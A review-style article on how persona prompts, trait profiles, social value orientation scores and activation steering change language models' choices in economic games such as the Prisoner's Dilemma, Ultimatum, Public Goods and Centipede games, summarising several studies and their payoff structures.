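# Instructed personality and value personas in language-model cooperation and aggression

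## What is an instructed personality, and what do the games measure?

An instructed personality is a character that a person gives a language model by describing it in words. Because a language model works by continuing text, the same model can answer the same question differently when a different description comes first. Researchers use this to make one model play many people. They write a persona prompt, a text that comes before the task and states who the model is, what it values or how it behaves. Then they give the model a decision with money or points at stake, such as how to divide a sum, how much to pay into a common fund, or whether to stand by a partner or betray them, and check whether the decision fits the description. Most of these decisions come from experimental economics, where researchers have used them for decades to study people.

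### Stances, trait profiles and numbers

The shortest personas, called attitude prompts, name only a stance. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) gives each player one line, either "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish". Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, an early study of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, instead wrote three biographies for each stance, so that no result would depend on a single wording. One of their competitive personas begins "You are a ruthless equities trader who prioritizes personal gain". They left the payoffs out of the biographies so that they could use the same character in different games.

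A trait profile describes a temperament. Nearly always it follows the Big Five, the five dimensions that psychologists most often use to describe human personality. Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, define them roughly as follows:

- openness: interest in new experiences and ideas, creativity
- conscientiousness: responsibility, organisation, drive towards goals
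- extraversion: sociability, activity, a taste for stimulation
- agreeableness: empathy, cooperativeness, tolerance of others
- neuroticism: emotional instability, sensitivity to stress

Researchers can describe a trait in a prompt with adjectives for its high or low end. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) uses word lists of this kind. A profile for high agreeableness might read "You are warm, trusting and considerate", and one for low agreeableness "You are cold, suspicious and quarrelsome". Neither profile mentions a game, so the model has to infer a move from the temperament, which makes a trait profile a harder test than a stance. Agreeableness is a partial exception because its definition already includes cooperativeness.

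Some personas contain numbers. Sakai and colleagues had each model fill in a 44-item Big Five questionnaire 20 times, averaged the scores on a scale from 1 to 5, and put the five averages into the prompt after the words "Your personality traits are as follows". In a further experiment they set one score at a time to 1 or 5 and left the others unchanged. A number can also state a preference over outcomes, as in "Value each dollar your partner receives at half a dollar of your own." Social value orientation (SVO) expresses this weight on other people's payoffs as an angle. A numerical preference lets the experimenter work out the correct move in advance, as the Prisoner's Dilemma below shows.

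### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

A persona prompt lasts only for the conversation and does not change the model. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples that display the trait, which changes its weights or adds a small set of new ones, so the trait persists without any instruction.

Activation steering works in between. While the model runs, the researcher adds a vector to its activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each word. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built such a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. They had the model answer 50 moral dilemmas under altruistic and under non-altruistic instructions, averaged the activations for each set of answers and subtracted the non-altruistic average from the altruistic one. The resulting vector points from less to more altruistic text, and a coefficient sets how strongly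 it is applied. When the model had $100 to share with a stranger, it gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with a coefficient of 3. Negative coefficients worked badly, because offers rose again below −2. Altruistic instructions alone also moved the activations along the altruism vector, which connects steering with prompting.

Most studies of cooperation and aggression use prompts, which Sun and Zhang call the common approach. Prompts cost almost nothing, and they work on commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot access. Studies disagree about whether prompts are weaker than more direct interventions. *FATE-5* (2026), which reviews earlier work on personality control, reports that prompts often express a trait less strongly. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods directly and found nearly the reverse. In its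 test of emotions on Llama 3.1 8B, the best prompts, which included example texts, produced the intended emotion in about 87% of open-ended answers. Steering reached about 75% with readable text, and 92% only at a strength that cut the fluency rating from 5 to 2.4 out of 5. However, prompts gave only limited control over intensity, although words like "slightly" and "strongly" changed the tone of the answers. So a null result from a prompt study is some evidence about the model, but a claim that a model was "twice as selfish" under a stronger adjective would need much more support.

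### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The game behind most of this literature is a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly although all do better if all cooperate. Two players choose at the same moment to cooperate or to defect. Phelps and Russell used these payoffs, in dollars, with the player's own payoff first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
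| **Player defects** | 7, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the partner cooperates, a player gets $7 for defecting and $5 for cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets $3 for defecting and nothing for cooperating. Defecting pays at least $2 more whatever the partner does, so two players who reason this way both defect and get $3 each, when they could have had $5 each by cooperating. The payoffs also meet a second condition, that the pair earns more in total when both cooperate ($10) than when only one does ($7). Without it, they could do as well or better by taking turns exploiting each other.

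For the half-a-dollar persona described above, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 5 + 2.5 = 7.5, and defecting is worth 7. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3.5 and defecting is worth 4.5. A model that follows the instruction should therefore do whatever it expects its partner to do. If the weight on the partner's payoff is above 0.75, the model should always cooperate, and if it is below 0.4, the model should always defect.

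Repetition changes the incentives, because today's move can affect what the partner does tomorrow. The classic example is tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. In the experiments a short script usually plays it, along with two even simpler opponents, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Over six rounds, the length that Phelps and Russell chose, a player's total comes to:

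| Player's strategy | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always defect | 42 | 18 | 22 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Cooperate, then defect in round six | 32 | 3 | 32 |

Constant defection is the best reply to a partner that always cooperates or always defects, but it does poorly against tit-for-tat, so researchers want all three opponents. A model that cooperates with a constant defector may be generous, inattentive or obedient to its persona, and its choices alone are not enough to tell which. Phelps and Russell added a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection, to see whether a model would coax it back into cooperating. Sakai and colleagues added a random player and grim trigger, which cooperates until its partner first defects and then always defects.

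The last row of the table shows a weakness of games with a known end. No round follows round six, so defection earns more again. If both players expect this, cooperating in round five brings no later reward either, and the same reasoning extends back to round one. Game theorists call this backward induction. People do not follow it strictly. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) puts human cooperation in the final round at 10 to 20%. The argument fails when the end is uncertain. If each round leads to another with probability *p*, cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner earns 5/(1 − *p*) on average, and constant defection earns 7 + 3*p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation earns more when *p* exceeds one half.

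Payoffs differ between studies. Sakai and colleagues use 5, 3, 1 and 0, which gives the same threshold of one half. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (Ong, Lye and colleagues, 2025) counts years in prison, with 0 for the lone defector, 1 each for mutual cooperation, 3 each for mutual defection and 5 for the betrayed player. These payoffs lower the threshold to one third, so cooperation is easier to sustain even before any personality is introduced. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) uses a simplified version of the game, Split or Steal, which keeps the choice between cooperating and defecting and is easier to embed in a conversation.

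The rest of the prompt can also conflict with the persona. Phelps and Russell told every player, including the selfless philanthropist, that "The object is to earn as much money as possible", and a few lines later asked for decisions consistent with the role. An altruist that defects is arguably following the instruction to earn money.

### Sharing and contributing

In the Dictator Game, one player receives a sum, say $100, and decides how much to give to another. The other player has no say, so the gift is about as clean a measure of generosity as these games offer. In the Ultimatum Game, the second player may reject the offer, and then both get nothing. A proposer may therefore offer $40 out of $100 from kindness or from fear of rejection, and comparing the offer with the same player's Dictator gift helps separate the two motives. Human proposers offer about 40% on average across the 37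 studies that Affonso cites.

The Public Goods Game extends the dilemma to a group. Each player decides how many tokens to put into a common pool, and the experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all players, regardless of who contributed. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten players and a multiplier of 3. Each token contributed becomes three, and each player receives 0.3 of a token. The contributor therefore loses 0.7 of a token, while the group as a whole gains 2.

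Each of ten players starts with 10 tokens and can contribute them to a pool, which is tripled and split equally among all ten. If everyone contributes, the pool of 100 grows to 300 and each player gets 30. If one player holds back, the pool of 90 grows to 270 and everyone gets 27, but the free-rider also keeps his original 10 and finishes with 37. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 10. A lone contributor ends up with 3 while the rest have 13. Holding back always earns a player 7 more tokens than contributing, whatever the others do, but if everyone holds back, each player ends up with a third of what they would have had if everyone had contributed.

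The game keeps this structure as long as the multiplier lies between 1 and the number of players, but versions differ a good deal. The players in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) face a multiplier of 5, so a token returns 0.5 to its owner and 5 to the group. They also read in the prompt that everyone ends up better off when contributions are high, which itself encourages them to contribute. Hu and colleagues carry each player's wealth over into the next round, so ten rounds of full contribution would turn 10 tokens into 590,490. The template in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) has a slot for the player's own personality and another for the odds that each fellow player has a given personality, so a persona study can vary both the model's personality and its beliefs about the other players' personalities.

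### What researchers count

The cooperation rate is the share of a player's moves that are cooperative, or in a Public Goods Game the share of tokens that go into the pool. The rate depends on how a study treats replies that contain no valid move. Phelps and Russell excluded games in which GPT-3.5 refused to play or answered invalidly, leaving 29,146 of 32,400 Prisoner's Dilemma games. Exclusions were more common for the competitive personas than for the cooperative ones. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, the script asks again up to twice and then records a defection, with a cap of 2% on such cases.

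Own payoff is what the player earns, and joint payoff is what all players earn together. Over six rounds at the payoffs above, two constant defectors earn 18 each, for a joint payoff of 36. If one of them switches to constant cooperation, the joint payoff rises to 42, all of which goes to the remaining defector. A higher joint payoff can therefore come from one player exploiting the other, so both measures are needed.

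Exploitability covers that case. It is how often a player keeps cooperating with a partner who defects, and Ong and colleagues measure it only against the opponent that always defects. They measure lying in a version where the players exchange one word, "cooperate" or "defect", before each round. The lying rate is the share of rounds in which a player's move differs from its announcement. A player who announces defection and then cooperates also counts as lying, so a high rate need not mean treachery.

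Bargaining studies also need the deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in an agreement. In the ultimatum game, this is the share of offers that the second player accepts. A hard bargainer may take a large share of each deal but close few deals, so the deal rate means little without the payoffs.

These numbers need a baseline, because models differ widely even without a persona. Affonso tested 25 models released up to early 2026 and found cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). A selfish persona can hardly lower GPT-5 Nano's rate. Phelps and Russell ran control prompts, including "You are a helpful assistant" and a blank prompt, and the effect of a persona is the difference from such a control.

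### Two purposes, two tests

Some researchers want stand-ins for human subjects. Lu, Aleta and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research*, list lower cost, tighter control over the experiment, easier replication and fewer ethical problems as advantages. For this purpose, a persona succeeds if it plays the way people of that description play, including their mistakes. Researchers test this by comparing its play with human data, and early models could differ greatly from people. Lu and colleagues report an experiment in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65.4% of one-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 37% for people.

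A simulated population has to vary as people do, as well as match their average. When Sakai and colleagues repeated their questionnaire, each model's answers had standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.39 on the five traits, compared with 0.66 to 0.90 in human samples. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets twenty runs of one model against many different people, but it shows why a simulator needs many personas rather than repeated runs of one.

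Others want to set the conduct of an agent that will act for somebody, for instance by negotiating a contract or buying supplies. The owner needs the agent to do what the persona prescribes, whether or not a person would behave that way, and to keep doing it when the partner turns hostile, the stakes change or the vendor replaces the model with a newer version. People high in agreeableness tend to cooperate more and to be easier to exploit, so a simulation of an agreeable person may be accurate if it keeps trusting a cheat for ten rounds. A purchasing agent that does the same with its owner's money has failed, unless the owner asked for that.

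## Does a model told to be selfish or altruistic play that way?

The earliest tests used instructions so plain that a wrong move was easy to spot. Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, gave four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 choices that the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin had given to people in 2002. Each choice is a Dictator Game in which one player picks between two fixed divisions of money. Some of the simulated players had no persona. The others first read one of three instructions: "You only care about fairness between players", "You only care about the total payoff of both players" or "You only care about your own payoff".

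Each line determines most of the choices in advance. The table shows this for three of Charness and Rabin's choices, where fairness means the smaller gap between the two payoffs. The deciding player's payoff comes first.

| Option 1 | Option 2 | Cares only about fairness | Cares only about the total | Cares only about own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 400 | 400, 750 | Option 1 | Option 2 | Either |
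| 600, 300 | 500, 700 | Option 2 | Option 2 | Option 1 |
| 200, 800 | 0, 0 | Option 2 | Option 1 | Option 1 |

In the first choice, 68% of the human subjects let the other player have the extra 350, and 31% took the equal split. In the last choice, a player who cares only about fairness should destroy 1,000 to remove a gap of 600, but none of the human subjects did.

Only text-davinci-003, the most capable of the four models, changed its choices to suit the instruction. With no persona, it chose the option with the larger total payoff. The three weaker models mostly gave the same answer whatever the instruction, so a failed persona experiment on a small or old model may only show that the model cannot relate a stated motive to a pair of payoffs. Horton also tested whether text-davinci-003 was reciting the results of a famous experiment. He asked it what share of the human subjects had picked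 a given option in four of the games, and its answers were far off. For example, it answered 43% for an option that everyone had chosen.

A later revision of the paper repeated the test on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek, with 100 plays of each game per persona. Without a persona, Llama leaned towards its own payoff and the others towards the larger total. With personas, the models followed the instructions almost perfectly. The main exceptions came in the destructive choice, where DeepSeek and Llama did not pick the 0, 0 option under the fairness persona. For simulating people, this counts in their favour, because no human subject picked it either.

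The researchers then looked for the mix of the three personas that had played as instructed that came closest to the human choices. For GPT-4o, the best mix was 53% selfish, 37% concerned with the total payoff and 10% concerned with fairness. The best mixes for the other three models had no fairness players. On a new set of two-stage games, in which the first player can leave the decision to the second, these mixed populations had about half the squared error of the same models without personas (0.094 against 0.182).

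Still, this is an easy test. The word "only" removes every competing motive, and no partner reacts to the choice.

### Fair and selfish bargainers

In the experiments in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (Guo, 2023), the partner could react. The first version used GPT-3.5. As Phelps and Russell describe it, all players had profit and strategic thinking as priorities, and half also had "social preferences". Both groups played much as people do, and players with social preferences accepted more offers. A December 2023 version used GPT-4 and a sharper contrast. Every player had to pretend to be a human whose features were payoff maximisation, strategic thinking and either "fairness concern" or "selfishness".

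Pairs of these players went through five rounds of an Ultimatum Game over $100, with 100 games for each pairing:

| Proposer | Responder | Mean offer | Offers rejected | Rejected when lower than the last offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | $28.55 | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| Selfish | Fair | $30.94 | 17.8% | 36.6% |
| Fair | Selfish | $38.83 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Fair | Fair | $40.28 | 4.4% | 16.4% |

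The selfish proposers offered about $30, roughly $10 less than the fair ones, who came close to the human average of 40%. That is still far above the smallest offer a purely selfish responder should accept, but the risk of rejection can explain it without any kindness. Selfish proposers cut their next offer by $3 to $4 on average after an acceptance and raised it by $5 to $6 after a rejection, which looks like a search for the lowest offer the partner would accept. Fair proposers also cut their offers, by $1 to $2.

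The responders' choices show that "fair" and "altruistic" are different instructions. A fair responder rejected a selfish proposer's offers more than three times as often as a selfish responder did, and each rejection cost both players money. An altruist who cared about the proposer would accept any offer, since rejection leaves the proposer with nothing. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) combines the two instructions. In its Ultimatum Game, the model plays the responder, and the paper compares a single "altruistic/fairness-focused" cohort with a neutral cohort and one under activation steering. If the combined cohort rejected a low offer, it would be acting fairly but not altruistically.

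Guo's players also played a five-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got $200 for mutual cooperation and $100 for mutual defection. When only one defected, the defector got $300 and the other got nothing. Cooperation stayed high only when both players were fair. It collapsed when one was selfish, because both kinds of player tended to defect after a defection. The two kinds differed most after a round in which they had defected and their partner had cooperated. Fair players tended to return to cooperation, while selfish players rarely did and kept exploiting their partners.

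GPT-4 had to give a reason for every move, and Guo used GPT-4 to classify the reasons, checking a random sample by hand. GPT-4 cited reputation for almost every cooperative move in the first four rounds, and altruism for fewer than 20%. Some players cooperated in the last round because they mistakenly believed that defecting would make their partner defect in the same round. The stated reasons may not be what caused the moves. If they are, much of the cooperation was strategic, which fits a prompt that asked every player to maximise its payoff.

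### Fifteen characters on GPT-3.5

Phelps and Russell replaced such lists of features with short biographies, three each for cooperative, competitive, altruistic and selfish characters. The altruists were a philanthropist, a social worker and an environmentalist, and the selfish characters were a strategist, a businessperson and a politician. Three neutral controls brought the total to 15 descriptions. They combined each description with 30 random draws of incidental features, such as the labels and order of the two options, the partner's pronoun, upper or lower case, and whether the model had to explain its choices. This produced 450 simulated participants, whose variation was roughly equivalent to the differences among human subjects.

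Each participant played the six-round Prisoner's Dilemma three times against each of four scripted partners: a constant cooperator, a constant defector, tit-for-tat, and the tit-for-tat that opens with defection. Phelps and Russell repeated all this on the March, June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and at two temperatures, the setting that controls how random the replies are. Temperature made almost no difference. The participants also played a one-round Dictator Game with five possible gifts, though nearly all of them gave either nothing or $2, half of the money. The mean cooperation rates, which in the Dictator Game are the share given away, were as follows, with the difference from the control group in brackets:

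| Persona group | Prisoner's Dilemma | Dictator Game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.67 (+0.11) | 0.44 (+0.26) |
| Cooperative | 0.62 (+0.06) | 0.38 (+0.20) |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Selfish | 0.41 (−0.15) | 0.05 (−0.13) |
| Competitive | 0.34 (−0.22) | 0.03 (−0.15) |

In both games, the groups rank in the order their descriptions suggest, but the sizes of the effects depend on the starting point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-3.5 already cooperated more than half the time without a character, so the selfish and competitive biographies had more room to lower cooperation than the kind ones had to raise it. In the Dictator Game, the controls gave little, and the kind biographies produced most of the change. Within each group, Prisoner's Dilemma cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 0.37 to 0.39, which is larger than the gap between altruists and competitors, so one cannot reliably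 guess the character from a single game.

Phelps and Russell recorded their predictions before running the games, and the results of the repeated game contradicted several of them. They expected cooperative characters to behave roughly like tit-for-tat. These characters did cooperate far more with partners that opened with cooperation than with partners that opened with defection, but in all three versions of the model they treated the constant defector and the defect-first tit-for-tat partner alike. Over six rounds, a real tit-for-tat player would cooperate once with the constant defector and three times with the defect-first partner, because the two would alternate moves. Phelps and Russell interpret the similar treatment as forgiveness towards constant defectors. It also means that the characters did not notice, or did not use, the fact that only the defect-first partner could be won back.

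Under the formal hypotheses, selfish characters would cooperate least and competitive ones slightly more. But in all three versions of GPT-3.5, the competitive characters cooperated less than the selfish ones. The results better fit the paper's informal conjecture that a competitor tries to keep the partner's payoff down, whereas a selfish player will sometimes cooperate to draw out cooperation that it can exploit later. In the two earlier versions, the selfish characters cooperated less with defectors. In the November version, the partner's strategy made no significant difference to how much they cooperated.

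Altruists should have cooperated with everyone, but only the November version came close, with cooperation rates of at least 0.75 against every partner. At that rate, an altruist facing a constant defector for six rounds earns $4.50 on average and the defector earns $36, whereas mutual defection would have given each of them $18. In the earlier versions, altruists cooperated less with defectors. This reaction did not shrink steadily across versions: an altruist's odds of cooperating with a constant defector were 0.46 times its odds with ordinary tit-for-tat in March, 0.16 times in June and 0.51 times in November. The November altruists differed from the March ones mainly in cooperating more with every partner. In the Dictator Game, the altruists most often gave half, a modest share for a "selfless philanthropist", and did not give significantly more than the cooperative characters.

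Phelps and Russell had predicted that every group would differ from the controls, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the controls played much like the cooperative group and reciprocated in the same way. A cooperative persona therefore made little difference to how GPT-3.5 played. The prediction that all three versions would play alike also failed, although they were released under the same product name within nine months.

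### The instruction to stay in role

Both of Phelps and Russell's game prompts contain the sentence "You will make decisions that are consistent with the role outlined earlier". This instruction could account for a good part of the personas' effect. It tells the model to choose as, for example, a ruthless trader would, and many novels and films show how such characters behave. Without it, a model might treat the biography as background and the payoffs as the task. The control prompts include the same sentence, so it cannot produce the differences between groups by itself, but it could enlarge them. Phelps and Russell never ran the games without it, so its effect is unknown.

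The other studies include similar sentences. Horton tells the player that it "only" cares about one thing, and Guo tells players to take on their features "when making decisions". *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) tells its characters, "Decide based on who you are, not what seems fair." None of these experiments tested a description without such an instruction. This hardly matters to somebody who wants an agent to behave in a certain way, since they can easily add the sentence. It matters more for simulation, because people in a laboratory are not ordered to act in character, and a population of models under such an order may be more extreme than the people it represents.

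Researchers can also easily try different wordings until one gives the expected result. The revised version of Horton's paper compares this to p-hacking, rerunning an analysis until it reaches statistical significance, and proposes that researchers report results under many variants of the prompt and publish their code. Phelps and Russell did something similar with their random formats and three wordings. A later section covers how much wording and format change the results compared with the payoffs.

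### Twenty characters, four open models

Split or Steal is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a conversation before each decision. If both players split, each gets 3 points; if both steal, each gets 1; if only one steals, the stealer gets 5 and the other gets nothing. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* uses 20 fictional Portuguese characters, each with a name, an age and a life story of two to four sentences. Pedro, 28, sells cars on commission and is friendly but looks after his own financial interests. Lúcia, 45, runs a grocery and still gives credit after customers have cheated her. Hugo, 27, works as a bouncer and retaliates when he feels betrayed.

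Four open models each played all 20 roles: Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 billion), Ministral 3 (3 billion), and the small Gemma 4 E4B. They ran at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7 but always made decisions at a temperature of zero. This made 160 sessions of 15 rounds each. GPT-4.1 mini played the opponent, a "virtual human" told to chat naturally in European Portuguese but not told how to play.

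Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Phi-4 and Ministral 3 split in every round of most sessions, at both temperatures. Claude Opus 4.6 rated nine of the 20 characters low on agreeableness, one of the Big Five traits, so such uniform cooperation means Phi-4 and Ministral 3 mostly ignored the less friendly characters. The Gemma models varied more. At the lower temperature, Gemma 3 often played grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift, a rule that repeats a move after the partner splits and changes it after the partner steals. At the higher temperature it moved towards tit-for-tat. Gemma 4 also mixed its strategies.

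The model probably mattered so much partly because some models already cooperate. A model that splits by default has no room to become kinder, and a short life story may be too weak to make it steal. GPT-5 Nano, by contrast, almost never cooperates even without a persona. This experiment cannot show how strong the defaults were, because all 160 sessions included a character and there was no neutral control.

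The set-up also favoured cooperation in ways that may have affected some models more than others. The players had to chat like strangers sharing stories, and the prompt banned words such as "strategy" and "payoff". They made each decision at zero temperature using the full history of the session, so a run of mutual splits could easily continue by itself. Ministral 3 often revealed its decision at the end of its chat message, which may have influenced its opponent's choice.

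Personas did affect play, mostly by changing how often characters exploited the opponent. The generous and dutiful characters did so least. The self-interested group did so most, along with an "Analytical" group of two characters, a philosophy student who keeps emotion out of her decisions and an economics student who likes a gamble. Neither description mentions greed. The Analytical group also had the lowest share of mutual splits, but it played only 16 sessions, so this could easily be a quirk of the two biographies. The groups that exploited most were also slightly more likely to be exploited, as one would expect if stealing provokes stealing. Even so, mutual splitting was the most common outcome in every group, including the self-interested one.

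Larger models also respond to such instructions, but they do not always play as the label suggests. The Split or Steal paper cites a 2025 experiment by Proverbio and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large cooperative or selfish personalities in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. The personalities changed how often the models defected, but not always in the direction game theory predicts. The language of the prompt also affected their play.

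The virtual human makes the Split or Steal results harder to interpret than those of Phelps and Russell, whose partners followed fixed scripts. Against a partner that never steals, a player who always splits, a tit-for-tat player and a grim-trigger player make identical moves, and the study classifies all three as "Always Split". Some sessions in that category may therefore involve a character who would have retaliated against a steal. Selfishness is easier to detect. Against a partner who always splits, a player who steals in all 15 rounds earns 75 points and one who always splits earns 45, so a car salesman described as self-interested who keeps splitting is not following his description. The paper proposes that future runs give the virtual human a cooperative, a reciprocal and a competitive policy in turn while keeping its conversational style the same.

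## Can a model be set to a given degree of concern for others?

Words like "selfish" and "altruistic" indicate whether a model should favor itself or others, but not by how much. An owner may want a purchasing agent to care somewhat about its supplier's profit, and a simulated population needs people at many points between selfless and ruthless. Researchers have used social value orientation (SVO), a scale of concern for others, to score models' choices and to write personas that include a number from the scale.

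### Six choices and an angle

The usual test is the slider measure, which Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011) introduced in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*. In each of its six questions, the person picks a place on a line between two ways of dividing points with a stranger. On the line from (85, 85) to (85, 15), with the person's own points first, they can lower the stranger's points by up to 70 without changing their own. On the line from (100, 50) to (50, 100), the person gives up one point for each point the stranger gains.

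The six lines connect four divisions in every possible pair, and each division suits one type of player. An altruist prefers (50, 100), and an individualist prefers (100, 50). A prosocial player, who wants both to do well, prefers (85, 85), and a competitor, who wants to finish ahead, prefers (85, 15). All four lie on a circle centred on (50, 50), which is why the formula subtracts 50 from each average:

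SVO = arctan((mean for the other − 50) / (mean for oneself − 50))

A person who always picks the largest total, and chooses (75, 75) on the line where the total is constant, averages 80 points for themselves and 80 for the stranger. Subtracting 50 from each average gives a ratio of 30/30, or 1, and an angle of 45 degrees. A person who wants only their own points, and leaves the stranger 85 on the line where their own share is fixed, averages 92.5 for themselves and 55.8 for the stranger. Their ratio is 5.8/42.5, or about 0.14, and their angle is about 8 degrees.

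Murphy and colleagues worked out what a perfectly consistent player of each type would score and put the boundaries halfway between neighbouring types:

| Band | Angle | Score of a perfectly consistent player |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | above 57.15° | 61.39° |
| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° | 37.09° to 52.91° |
| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° | −7.82° to 7.82° |
| Competitive | below −12.04° | −16.26° |

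Personas that put different weights on the other player's payoff can get the same angle. A persona that values a dollar for its partner as much as half a dollar for itself would score 37.09 degrees, as would one with any other fixed weight between 0.43 and 1. Any positive weight below 0.41 gives 7.82 degrees. People score between these values because they often choose a point in the middle of a line, for example because they dislike unequal outcomes. Nine optional questions separate players who want equality from those who want the largest total, since both count as prosocial on the first six.

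People answer the questions consistently. When 46 people took the test twice, a week apart, their angles correlated at 0.915 and 41 of them stayed in the same band.

### How well the angle predicts what people do

The angle predicts cooperation only modestly. Murphy and colleagues had 100 people take the test and then play a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma for money, and the correlation between angle and cooperation was 0.24. *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, Parks and Joireman, 2009) pooled many such experiments and found an average correlation of 0.30, with 0.23 when participants were paid and 0.39 when they were not. Language models play for imaginary points, so the unpaid figure is arguably the fairer comparison. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) pooled studies of many personality measures and found that SVO had the strongest link to choices in social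 dilemmas.

A correlation of 0.30 means that SVO accounts for about 9% of the variation in people's choices. A simulated population whose choices followed its assigned SVO angles exactly would therefore resemble people less than one whose choices followed them loosely. An agent acting on somebody's behalf, however, should follow its assigned angle closely.

### Value rationality

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models*, appear to have been the first to use social value orientation (SVO) to test whether a model told to hold a value acts on it. They asked each model to describe a person who was altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or "hyper-competitive", told it to pretend to be that person, and then asked it the six SVO slider questions. In one condition, the model also had to write a goal for itself before answering.

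Zhang and colleagues call the fit between a model's assigned value and its choices "value rationality". To chart it, they took the difference between the measured angle and the target angle and subtracted it from 60. The targets were 57.15 degrees for altruistic, 45 for prosocial, 0 for individualistic and −12.04 for competitive. They set the altruistic and competitive targets at the edges of those values' bands because most models could not reach a perfect score. A model told to be altruistic whose choices gave an angle of 34.5 degrees was 22.65 degrees short of the target and scored 37.35.

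The study tested eight models ten times each: GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3.5, an early Claude, and four open 13-billion-parameter models related to Meta's LLaMA. GPT-4 came closest to the target on all four values, and Claude was second. The other six performed similarly. Nearly all the models did well as prosocial players and badly as competitive ones. The paper contradicts itself on altruism, listing it among the easier values in one comparison and among the harder ones in another.

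Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models reluctant to be competitive, but the scoring may explain part of the gap. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found that most models prefer equal splits in allocation games even without a persona, and more strongly than people do. A player who always seeks equality scores 37.48 degrees on the slider measure. That player would get more than 52 of the 60 points when told to be prosocial and about 10 when told to be competitive, even if it ignored both instructions.

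Writing a goal always helped the newer version of GPT-3.5, which powered ChatGPT, but did not reliably help the older one. In one sample conversation, the model was playing an altruist and set itself the prosocial goal of an equal share for both players. On a line where giving the stranger more points would not have reduced its own, it then chose (85, 50) and explained that the 85 were for the stranger, when they were its own. A low score on this test can therefore mean that the model resisted the value, misunderstood it or misread the question.

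A model can also show an SVO easily on the slider questions, since the angle is computed from those same answers. The questions involve no partner who can respond. An agent set to 37 degrees should also behave like a 37-degree person in games that never mention the scale.

### Fifty-six profiles in the Centipede Game

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, tested this with the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take from a pot or pass. Taking ends the game and gives that player three quarters of the pot, while passing makes the pot grow and gives the other player the choice.

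| Step | Who decides | If they take, A gets | If they take, B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | B | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | A | 90 | 30 |
| 4 | B | 40 | 120 |
| 5 | A | 150 | 50 |
| 6 | B | 60 | 180 |
| Nobody takes, zero-end game | | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody takes, fair-end game | | 140 | 140 |

If A passes at step 1 and B takes at step 2, A ends up with 20 instead of 30. If B passes too, A can take 90. By backward induction, the game should end at step 1 if both players are selfish. B would take at step 6 in either version, so A should take at step 5, B at step 4, and so on.

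People play differently. Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*, gave people the slider test, then had 164 of them play the zero-end game twice and 162 play the fair-end game twice. In the zero-end game most pairs stopped at step 2 or 3, and the chance that a player took rose by about 12 percentage points per step. In the fair-end game it stayed near 20% at every step, and many pairs reached the equal split. The angle matters a little in this game too. Games between two people below 22.5 degrees ended at step 2.92 on average, games with one person above that line at 3.20, and games with two at 3.43.

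Saponara, Abels and colleagues put each of the sample's 56 different sets of slider answers into a model's prompt. The prompt listed the six questions with the person's choices, the resulting angle and the name of its band, and an instruction to act accordingly. In a second version, the model had to predict what a person with these answers would choose. The researchers recorded the model's probabilities of taking and passing at each step, then averaged them over the 56 profiles, weighting each by how common it was in the sample.

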